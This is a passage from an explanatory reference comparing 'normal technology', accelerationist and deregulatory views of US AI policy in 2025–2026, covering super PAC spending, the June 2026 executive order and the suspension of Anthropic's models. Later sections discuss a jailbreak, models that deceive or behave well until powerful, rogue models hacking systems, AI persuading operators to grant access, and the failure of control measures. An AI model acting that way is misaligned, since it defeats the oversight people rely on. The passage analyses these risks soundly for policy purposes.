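
He also accepts a fair amount of law. Fraud, discrimination and defective products remain illegal when someone uses AI, and agencies can still investigate companies and recall goods. He favors voluntary standards, which companies can revise faster than legislators can amend a statute. He allows some precaution when the threatened harm is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. In a 2013 article on technology panics, he recommended "resiliency" over bans and advance regulation, by which he meant mainly education, labeling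 and transparency.

Thierer's approach differs from the normal-technology program mainly in what must be in place before anyone is hurt. Under his approach, the state mostly applies general laws after someone complains. But a person who loses a job because of a biased hiring program may never learn that a program was involved, and an agency without technical staff may not be able to tell her. Narayanan and Kapoor want incident reports, access for outside researchers and public expertise in place beforehand, partly so that ordinary law can work. Thierer would regard at least some of those duties as burdens on innovation, and he wants Congress to override many of the state laws that impose them.

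The two approaches could still lead to the same rules for a given product. For a photo editor or a delivery scheduler, hardly anyone in either camp would want more than existing law. The approaches differ most when harm is hard to notice or trace.

### The race with China

Vance gave the clearest statement of the national-power argument at the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". He also said excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. He criticized European digital rules by name, and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration.

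The speech was less hostile to government than those lines suggest. Vance promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and to keep adversaries from getting dangerous capabilities. He said AI should be free of ideological bias and that the administration would put American workers at the center of its policy. He also said that not all safety concerns would "go out the window". He compared AI to the steam engine and Bessemer steel, and he doubted that it would ever replace human beings. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree with much of his forecast, though not with its tone.

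In its strongest form, the argument is that rules in one country do not stop a technology that another country is also building. If the United States slows down and China does not, the world gets the same systems a little later, from a government that censors its citizens and uses technology to watch them. Other countries then build their schools, hospitals and armies around that government's products, and changing suppliers is expensive. Vance warned that some countries had already learned this by buying cheap surveillance cameras and telecommunications equipment from authoritarian states.

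The argument depends on how much a lead matters. Moriarty (2026) reported in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* that Sacks estimated the United States was six to nine months ahead and could lose that lead by overregulating. A year earlier, according to Reuters, Sacks had put Chinese models three to six months behind. If superintelligence is near and the first country to build it gains a decisive advantage, a few months could matter more than anything else in politics. If AI is a normal technology, how well a country uses the AI it has matters much more than a few months' lead. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding found in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that earlier industrial revolutions favored the countries that spread new technologies widely through their economies, which were not always the ones that led in invention.

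Sacks has also made a more personal case against the people he calls doomers. In an August 2025 post, he wrote that their predictions of a runaway leader had failed, and called the result a "Goldilocks" scenario. That October he accused Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and calls for AI reform grew, Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated". In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said of the public's fears, "I think this is becoming a panic".

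Questioning someone's motives does not show that the danger they warn about is unreal, and critics can make the same accusation against Sacks. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group opposed to the administration, points to his extensive investments in AI and cryptocurrency and argues that his policies benefit the industry. Whatever their motives, either Sacks or Anthropic could be right about AI safety.

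Sacks has also told worried AI companies that they do not need Washington's permission to slow down, a point that Bolt (2026) reported approvingly in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. That is true, and it is a fair challenge to an executive who warns of disaster while building the next model. But a company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its competitors. Sacks thinks the United States cannot slow down alone because it also has competitors, and if that is a good reason for the country to keep going, it partly excuses companies that do the same.

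Sacks was no longer the White House "AI czar" by June 2026, though CBS News still called him a top Trump adviser on AI in September. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, described the president's own position that month as an "accelerationist AI doctrine". Gold (2026), in *New Trump AI adviser won’t fix industry’s problems*, saw little reason to expect a newly appointed adviser to change the debate on safety.

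Yet the administration had by then set up the testing arrangement that Conner called "de facto" licensing. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in October. It commissioned a report on the risks of AI in cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of the models themselves, and asked the official Emil Michael to set up a way of reporting incidents. These steps are less at odds with deregulation than they seem, because a government that considers AI vital to national power has equally good reasons to remove obstacles for the industry and to keep control of it.

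### Speeding AI up without removing rules

The race with China also shows why acceleration and deregulation differ. A government can speed up AI by spending money, without repealing any rules. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, wrote that the Trump administration had bet its economic platform on AI and was "pouring billions into the sector". In August 2025 the federal government also agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, and a libertarian might well object to both the spending and the stake.

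Congress could speed up permits for data centers with or without deregulation. It could exempt data centers from environmental review, or it could pay for more reviewers so that the same review takes four months instead of twelve. Developers get a faster answer either way, but the public keeps the protection of the review only in the second case.

Export promotion usually gives the government more to do, because officials have to choose which products to support, arrange loans or diplomatic help, and set conditions for buyers. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 combines measures like these with deregulation, so neither label fully describes it.

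Deregulation does not always speed up AI development. A state that repeals its rules on hiring software reduces compliance work for employers, but probably does not make the next generation of models arrive any sooner.

Like the accelerationists, Narayanan and Kapoor want public money for electricity grids, open data and training. But while subsidies to build larger models and subsidies to help a county hospital use existing ones are both pro-AI policies, only the second kind clearly promotes diffusion as Narayanan and Kapoor use the term.

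### Leading the Future and the 2026 elections

The policy program of Andreessen's firm is milder than his manifesto. The firm consistently asks governments to regulate how people use AI rather than how companies develop it. In its December 2025 roadmap for federal legislation, it asked Congress to punish harmful uses, protect children, set a national standard for what developers disclose about their models, and fund research and computing infrastructure. States could still police harmful uses within their borders, while the federal government would regulate development. As written, much of this would fit in the normal-technology program.

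The founders' political spending is a better guide to their priorities. In August 2025, investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reported that it had raised $100 million and aimed to defeat candidates who favored stricter rules. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reported that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Lonsdale, who had interviewed Verdon about e/acc, also backed the super PAC.

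According to Gage (2026) in *The AI factions*, the network believes that AI will bring abundance, that regulation helps incumbents and China, and that one federal law should override the states. This platform combines the manifesto, Thierer's suspicion of rules made in advance, and the race Sacks describes. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes the practical aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

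Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, supported candidates who wanted stronger safeguards. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and groups that hide their donors. That total covers both sides, so it does not measure support for deregulation.

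The largest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. As enacted, the law mainly requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, both of which Narayanan and Kapoor support. The race is an imperfect comparison of the two camps, because Leading the Future chose its target before the governor signed the bill, and the legislature's version also banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models. Still, the network kept spending after the law became milder.

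Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Leading the Future had defeated one author of an AI law but had not gained an obvious ally.

The network did worse in the contested general election races. The table uses Sataua's figures, except the North Carolina figure, which comes from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

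| Race | Position of Leading the Future | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th (primary) | Against Alex Bores (D) | More than $8.1 million | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | For Darline Graham (R) | $4.8 million | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st | For Aaron Flint (R) | $590,428 | Flint lost |
| North Carolina 1st | For Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | $509,000 | Buckhout won the primary and lost in November |
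| Florida 25th | For Jared Moskowitz (D) | $259,574 | Moskowitz won |

The South Carolina figure includes Building the Future, a linked super PAC that promotes data centers. White gives a lower total of about $4.1 million. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, attacked her over the support and called her "Data Center Darline".

The table leaves out the safe seats, where most of the network's general-election money went. A super PAC can raise its success rate by giving to candidates who will win anyway. Leading the Future modeled itself on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, showed that Fairshake's side won all 74 races where its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

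By October, Leading the Future was losing momentum. It reported no new donations for the third quarter, according to Hashim and Irwin. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and observers told Sledge that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent. Groups that wanted more safety rules or were hostile to the industry outspent its side by $44.4 million to $27.9 million, according to Gage, who used a tracker run by the newsletter Transformer.

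These results support only limited conclusions. Republicans lost many close races that year, including most of those in which either AI network backed them. Voters also rejected the industry's position in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers, but people can oppose a data center because of their electricity bill and have no opinion on model audits. Election results also don't show how many legislators quietly dropped a bill because they feared being targeted as Bores was.

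In these elections, the money could not protect the industry's allies where voters had a real choice. But we can't infer much from the results about support for the normal-technology program. Gage counts three factions that spent heavily (the technology right, the AI safety movement and anti-industry populists), and none of them campaigned for better-staffed agencies and wider use of AI.

### Four questions for sorting proposals

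Slogans are a poor guide to which program a proposal belongs to, since Andreessen Horowitz and Narayanan and Kapoor both say they want to regulate uses of AI. The following four questions are this reference's own tool for telling proposals apart:

1. What harm does it address, and has that harm occurred?
2. Who enforces it, with what staff and money?
3. If it removes a rule, what replaces the rule?
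4. Who holds more power afterwards?

Most American states allow only lawyers to give legal advice. People in both camps could support loosening these bans to let AI systems give it too. This would address a known harm, since many people cannot afford a lawyer. But the bans also protect people from bad advice, which can lead them to lose a home or custody of a child.

A legislature could repeal the ban and leave clients to sue if the advice is wrong. Thierer's principles would usually favor this. The legislature could instead replace the ban with a duty to report complaints and an office to investigate them. Utah's Supreme Court tried something similar in 2020, when it let approved companies offer legal services without the usual lawyer ownership and created an office to supervise them and collect data on harm to clients. A supporter of the normal-technology program should prefer this kind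 of replacement, provided the office has enough staff to read the complaints. With two employees and no technical expert, the office may achieve little more than repeal would.

Who gains power is harder to judge. Repeal takes power from the legal profession, and clients may gain it if they can choose among many services. If one company advises most of the state's tenants and most of its landlords, that company gains it instead. An accelerationist who cares mainly about national strength might accept that outcome if the company is American, but Narayanan and Kapoor would not.

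The first question can easily become unfair to people who fear superintelligence, because they argue that some harms must never occur even once. A harm that has not happened yet can still justify action, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want better screening of synthetic DNA orders before anyone uses AI to start an epidemic. The answer affects how much a government should be willing to restrict people based on a forecast.

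## Why each side rejects pauses and licensing

Both camps point out that rivals are only months behind the leading American AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that restricting those companies would achieve little because others would soon have the same capabilities, while accelerationists conclude that it would be a disaster because China would take the lead. The two cases against licensing otherwise have little in common, and evidence against one may not weaken the other.

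### The normal-technology case

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the liberal principle that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs those people can reasonably reject. They think forecasts of AI catastrophe are such beliefs and therefore cannot justify requiring developers to get permission. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replied that the two do not apply this standard to their own concerns that AI will entrench discrimination and erode social trust, harms about which reasonable people also disagree.

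The reply is more convincing about trust than about discrimination. Lawmakers who ban biased hiring software don't need a forecast, because they can point to applicants it has unfairly rejected. Nobody has comparable evidence that AI will erode trust across a whole society.

The *AI 2027* authors also deny that catastrophic misalignment is "speculative" in a way that nuclear war is not. They note that the middle half of estimates on the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16 to 40 percent, and that two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold over the yearly risk of dying in one. Their main warning comes from March 2020, when some commentators thought a global pandemic too uncertain to worry about because the virus might not spread elsewhere as it had in Wuhan. This is a good argument for preparing early, which Narayanan and Kapoor also favor.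 But it does not show which pandemic restrictions would have done more good than harm, and people still argue about that.

A restriction has to be effective as well as justified. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with nuclear weapons. Limiting the spread of those weapons took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and it was possible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no such bottleneck for AI, since the main techniques are public and widely available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. Criminals would ignore a licensing rule, and it would not bind foreign developers. To keep dangerous capabilities scarce, the government would next have to restrict open-weight models, then paid online access to capable models, and perhaps the movement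 of researchers between countries.

They cite encryption as a precedent. The federal government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed back doors into private communications, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The comparison has limits, because encryption mainly protects the people who use it, while a model that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first.

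Advanced chips are the most obvious candidate for an AI input that governments could restrict as they do uranium. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control of weights once they publish them. The law may be a greater obstacle. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

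The AI Futures Project also objects that Narayanan and Kapoor argue against banning open models while leaving companies alone, a policy hardly anyone proposes. Its members would start with rules for the largest companies and treaties between governments, because they expect those companies to reach dangerous capabilities long before open-source developers do. Such rules could be useful even if they failed to stop every copy, since a three-month delay before a model spreads could give a hospital time to repair its software.

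A third argument is that limiting the number of developers creates single points of failure. When many products rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If someone steals the model's weights, a society that relied on keeping them secret has few other defenses. And only researchers at a few companies would have the deep access that safety research needs. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor add that this approach can make AI systems more powerful. A chatbot can better judge whether a user is malicious if it can read the user's search history, so a company that trusts its model more than its users has a reason to give the model more private data.

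The *AI 2027* team asks whether a government could tighten sanctions on terrorists more easily in a world with a few large banks or one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. A few banks are easier to command, but they also do more damage when they fail, as they did in 2008. Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on surviving a failure, while their critics put more on being able to give an order that everyone must follow. A cheap license with a quick decision would concentrate the market less than a slow and expensive one, because it would keep out fewer newcomers.

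Narayanan and Kapoor argue that resilience makes nonproliferation largely unnecessary. Someone planning a biological attack still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can watch for all three. But in 2026 the two conceded that slow diffusion, the basis of their economic forecast, offers no protection from misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether defenders gain more than attackers from each new capability, and on someone paying for the defenses. By their own account, the federal government has done too little.

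### The accelerationist case

Accelerationists first argue that delay does harm. By Andreessen's reasoning, if delaying self-driving cars for a year leads to 600,000 deaths, delaying them for 30 days leads to about 49,000. The argument is therefore much stronger against an open-ended pause than against a short review. A review of a new language model probably would not delay the cars at all.

The second premise is that China will not wait. The AI Futures Project answers that the United States and China could agree to slow down together, or to keep advanced chips from rogue states. An accelerationist can reply that no such agreement exists and that each side would suspect the other of cheating. This reply is a strong argument against slowing down alone, but it gives little reason not to try negotiating.

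Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that countries have to race, at least over safety rules for AI in use, because most victims of an accident caused by a badly supervised system live in the country that allowed it. They compare this with nuclear power, which never set off a race like the one over nuclear weapons. But their Knight First Amendment Institute essay explicitly leaves out military AI. The *AI 2027* team considers that a serious omission, because armed forces depend on models from civilian companies, so governments will hesitate to restrain those companies.

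Third, accelerationists expect incumbents to capture any licensing body. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to acquire their own regulation and use it to keep competitors out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made this suspicion more plausible in May 2023, when he urged senators to create an agency to license the most capable models. But large companies have also opposed safety rules, such as those in SB 1047, so their support for a rule is poor evidence of its purpose.

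Companies can also influence policy without a licensing body. According to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, opposition from technology executives helped lead President Trump to withdraw a draft order on AI testing hours before he was due to sign it in May 2026. An agency that has to publish its reasons and defend them in court might be harder to capture than a White House that chief executives can call directly.

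The last premise is that the dangers are imaginary. Even if Andreessen is right that machines have no desires, they can still do great harm. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. According to CSIS, federal agencies scrambled for access and the Treasury secretary called an urgent meeting with financial executives. These events make it much harder to dismiss every danger as science fiction, though they don't show that an AI system will escape human control.

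### What makes an intervention extraordinary

Thompson, whom Narayanan and Kapoor replied to in May 2026, thinks that most urgent disputes about AI policy are really about whether AI is a normal technology. He says a normal technology can still create bubbles and monopolies and go through a period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up, as meatpacking and coal mining did. The opposing camp expects AI to start improving itself. He cites Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, who gave a 60 percent chance that it would do so by 2028. The first country whose AI does might gain a lasting advantage over the rest.

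Thompson connects the label to trade policy in a passage that the Knight First Amendment Institute essay quotes. He says he can understand a plan to treat AI as normal and "let Nvidia export powerful chips to China", or a plan to treat it as abnormal and stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Chips are a valuable export if AI resembles electricity, but selling them to a rival would be reckless if the first country to build self-improving AI wins permanently.

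Narayanan and Kapoor call chip controls modest because countries routinely restrict exports of sensitive goods to keep a lead. A government can do this with an ordinary technology such as a jet engine, so classifying AI as "normal" does not settle which chips Nvidia may sell abroad.

They also thought that Thompson had left "extraordinary" too vague, so they proposed three criteria for judging how extraordinary an intervention is. The first is whether it is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of harm that officials expect but have not seen. A precautionary intervention is even more extraordinary if less restrictive measures could address the same danger. The second criterion is whether the burden falls on people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse. The third is whether officials bypass normal lawmaking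 through emergency declarations, executive orders or other unilateral powers.

A measure can be extraordinary without having all three marks, but it needs stronger justification for each additional mark it has. Narayanan and Kapoor do not say how to weigh the marks. The second mark also assumes a view about who is to blame. Someone who fears loss of control would say that the developer of an uncontrollable system is directly responsible for what it does, so a restriction on that developer would not have the second mark.

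### The June 2026 order and the withdrawn models

Mythos briefly made licensing a real possibility in Washington. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested approving AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. The industry and other officials objected. According to CSIS, a leaked version of the May draft order would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model under a voluntary arrangement. The order Trump signed on June 2 cut the maximum to 30 days.

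Much of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), resembles the resilience measures that Narayanan and Kapoor had asked for the month before. It directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. The order could not provide new money because only Congress can do that.

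The rest of the order covers testing. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom the government helps select. Under a separate clause, nothing in the testing section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance.

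Most major developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models, so CSIS expected little to change. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that developers that take part may get closer help from security agencies but also face more probing questions about how they designed and trained their models.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received a letter on June 12 ordering it to cut off every foreign national from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including people inside the United States and its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut down both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order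 unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, in which someone asks Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government did not publish its evidence.

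The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1. The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic had first agreed to proactively look for and address security risks. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner argued that the company could hardly have ignored what had just happened to its rival. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release. Conner grants that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but he objects that Congress had not explicitly authorized such a system and that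 officials ran it in near-total secrecy. In October he added in Lawfare that outsiders still did not know which models the unpublished framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Narayanan and Kapoor published their criteria before any of this happened. The table applies those criteria to the June events and to the measures the two discussed in May.

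| Measure | Precautionary? | Burdens people not responsible? | Bypasses normal lawmaking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | Yes, but briefly | Only developers that agree | Yes, through an executive order |
| Chip export controls | Yes | Yes: chipmakers and their customers | Partly: Congress gave the power, officials write the rules |
| Mandatory licensing | Yes | Yes: all covered developers | Only if a president acts without Congress |
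| June 12 order | Mostly: officials suspected a flaw but reported no harm | Yes: Anthropic and its customers | Largely: a letter with no public reasons |

The June 12 order counts as more extraordinary than a licensing law would, even though it lasted less than three weeks. A law can set a deadline, require officials to give reasons, and let a company appeal. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Narayanan and Kapoor would still oppose a licensing law because of the first two marks.

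Voluntary testing is the hardest case to judge, because it depends on what happens to a company that declines. Before June 12 the arrangement looked optional, but afterward a developer had reason to think it might lose a product if it refused. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, had already warned that the June 2 order relied on broad executive discretion and avoided ordinary rulemaking. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, made the opposite complaint, that the order created a workable framework but did not make it mandatory. A statute could address both complaints. Without one, Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers at least know whether the government is reviewing them.

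Supporters of light regulation had mostly won the argument over the June 2 order, and some welcomed it with reservations. In The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*, Juan Londono of the Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction but warned that its vague criteria for covered models and trusted partners gave the executive branch broad discretion that it could use against particular companies.

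The restrictions that followed left the industry "reeling", according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). The industry had bet heavily on Trump's laissez-faire approach, and some people now wished for a return to Biden-style regulation. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), a geopolitical assessment, made the usual argument about China against the administration's limits, warning that they could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models abroad.

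But someone who wants to protect a lead over China could also support the June 12 order, because it kept a leading company's best models away from foreigners. Thierer's case for permissionless innovation offers much less support for such an order.

### The loss-of-control objection

Neither program would stop a company from building a system that its own staff could not control. Narayanan and Kapoor favor mandatory audits, but an auditor who found something alarming could not halt the work. Most accelerationists would require less than that.

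The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, considers this the central mistake. It expects AI companies to use their models to build better models, and those to build still better ones, until the results far exceed human abilities within two to ten years. Slow adoption by hospitals and courts would not help, because the users who matter most in this scenario are the AI companies themselves, government officials and the armed forces. The companies know the technology better than anyone, and regulation barely slows their internal use of it.

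They accept that monitoring and access controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, and might work indefinitely if it stayed there, but they expect these controls to fail beyond that point. They borrow a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided attackers into the Israeli intelligence service Mossad, which no defense can stop, and everyone else, for whom a good password is enough. An organization facing an opponent like Mossad must also ensure that its own agents are loyal, which in the case of AI means alignment.

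In their original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities may increase indefinitely, but they distinguish capability from power, meaning the ability to change the world. A very capable system without access to money, weapons or critical networks has little power, and people decide what access it gets. Engineers can already limit this access, for example by giving each program only the permissions it needs and building circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold.

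Narayanan and Kapoor also expect dangerous systems to fail early. If a robot broke traffic laws because someone told it to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, people would stop using it long before they would put it in charge of a factory. A system might instead behave well until it has enough power to do otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they treat it as an engineering problem that researchers can address by examining a model's internal workings and using other AI systems to catch deception.

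This answer depends on organizations being careful about what they hand over. The *AI 2027* team cites Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update. X took it down briefly, and when it returned, millions of people went on asking it for facts. This careless release was far less serious than a takeover, but it is evidence against the idea that a system reliably loses users when it behaves badly. Conner's article for the Center for American Progress also refers to many incidents, disclosed in 2026, in which rogue models hacked computer systems.

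The two sides disagree most about whether defenses will improve as fast as the AI systems they are meant to contain. If defenses keep up, a pause would give up benefits for little in return, but if they fall behind, audits and disclosure would document the problem without solving it. Andreessen simply denies that a machine could want to escape. The founders of effective accelerationism cannot offer similar reassurance, because they welcome intelligence that outgrows its makers.

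### Testing the premises

Some of these premises could fail on new evidence, and others are mostly about values.

| Premise | What would weaken it |
|---|---|
| The state needs reasons that people cannot reasonably reject | No observation, though strong evidence of danger would supply such a reason |
| Nobody can enforce nonproliferation | Rivals fall years behind, or chip controls hold them back |
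| Fewer developers make society more fragile | Licensed systems fail less often and do no more damage |
| Resilience can do the job instead | Attackers keep the advantage after defenders get good tools and enough money |
| Delay costs growth and lives | Reviews end without holding up useful products |
| China will not wait | China accepts limits that others can verify |
| Incumbents will capture the licensing body | Such a body regularly approves newcomers over incumbents' objections |
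| The dangers are imaginary | Serious incidents, or repeated warning signs in tests |

Andreessen's belief that growth is good and the e/acc founders' wish to spread intelligence through the universe belong with the first row because no experiment could refute them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also made testable predictions. In the 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they forecast that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others "to act against their own self-interest", because they think human performance at this task is already close to the limit. The forecast matters for policy because a system that can talk its operator into granting access does not need to break in, and they think AI will be much easier to control if the fear of superhuman persuasion turns out to be unfounded.

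In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This does not strictly refute Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast. They had already discussed an earlier study in which AI tried to persuade people to donate a £20 bonus to charity, and objected that people often donate willingly. They had also allowed for minor human limitations such as impatience, which might explain part of the AI's advantage.

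But the result badly weakens their reasoning. If professionals were near the limit of persuasion, a machine could not do almost three times as well. The AI Futures Project had argued that there was no reason to place the limit at the human level, and it now has the stronger case on persuasion in general. The narrower forecast will be hard to test, because researchers cannot ethically persuade volunteers to ruin themselves. Fraud cases may provide the most useful evidence.

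Narayanan and Kapoor were more cautious on self-improvement, conceding that AI systems doing AI research might speed up the invention of new methods without limit. But they thought automation was more likely to increase gradually than to take off at a single moment. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February.

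An increase of at least 26-fold in six months is gradual only in that there was no single jump. The *AI 2027* team anticipated this point, writing that its own forecast contains no discontinuity either, and that the face of Mount Everest is continuous too, but "you still wouldn't want to ski down it". However, a share of the work cannot exceed 100 percent, so this rate of growth has to end soon. The figure also measures who leads the research, not how fast the research produces better models. If Claude took over a quarter of the work and did it at the same speed as before, progress would be no faster.

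Faster invention would not change Narayanan and Kapoor's economic forecast, which rests on slow adoption. It would be a bigger problem for their case against nonproliferation. If AI research speeds up, models will improve more during the few months that restrictions can delay their spread, and hospitals and power companies will have more new threats to prepare for in the same time. Both the delay and the defenses they want governments to build before it ends would then be more valuable than they assumed.

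## What it means to regulate concrete harms

Suppose hiring software rejects a 58-year-old applicant because of her age. Both camps agree that the employer has broken the law and that governments should regulate harmful uses like this one rather than the underlying models. They can still disagree about whether the employer must tell her that software scored her application, whether the company that sold the software shares the blame, and whether the state should pay anyone to look for such cases.

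### The case for relying on existing law

Thierer can rely on existing law to govern much of AI because most laws describe a wrong without mentioning the tool used to commit it. Fraud is illegal whether the swindler writes a letter or clones a voice, and an employer may not reject applicants because of their race, whether a manager or a program decides. Product liability and consumer protection law work the same way.

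According to *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025), American regulators spent years before ChatGPT applying each sector's rules to predictive software in employment, credit, housing and public benefits. In 2022, for example, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders they had to give rejected borrowers specific reasons even when a complex algorithm had made the decision.

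*Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates*, from the R Street Institute, where Thierer works, makes this argument in response to Colorado's 2024 AI Act. It recommends turning first to existing agencies, rules and courts, and acting on real cases of discrimination. It warns that broad paperwork duties fall hardest on small companies and open-source developers. A special AI law can also distort choices. If an employer has to assess software for bias but not a prejudiced manager who reads résumés, it has a reason to keep using the manager.

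Some people who make this argument would still add one or two duties. In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, former White House AI adviser Dean Ball proposed a federal law recognizing that the common law, which judges develop case by case, applies to AI systems. The law would require companies to tell the public how they are developing AI, but it would not regulate how they do so.

The normal-technology view also begins with existing law. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* describes the view's supporters as wanting to strengthen existing frameworks and the institutions that apply them. This requires new duties or more money, whereas a deregulator can accept the frameworks as they are. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the Flash Crash of 2010, when stock prices plunged within minutes and automated trading probably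 played a part. Market manipulation was already illegal, but the ban did not prevent the crash, which could happen without anyone intending it. Regulators responded with new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading.

### Where existing law falls short

The same essay describes a tool that the hospital software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing the tool was partly predicting what doctors already knew.

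Suppose a patient dies after such a tool fails to raise an alarm. To sue, the family has to find out that the hospital used the tool, then show that an alarm would have come in time and that the doctors would have acted on it. The hospital can blame the software company, which can reply that the tool only gave advice and the doctor made the decision.

Strict liability for every missed case might not help. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about its chilling effect on technology, and a company facing enormous damages might withdraw a tool that still saved some patients. They also note that liability law's application to AI is often unclear. Clearer rules could therefore help both injured people and software companies.

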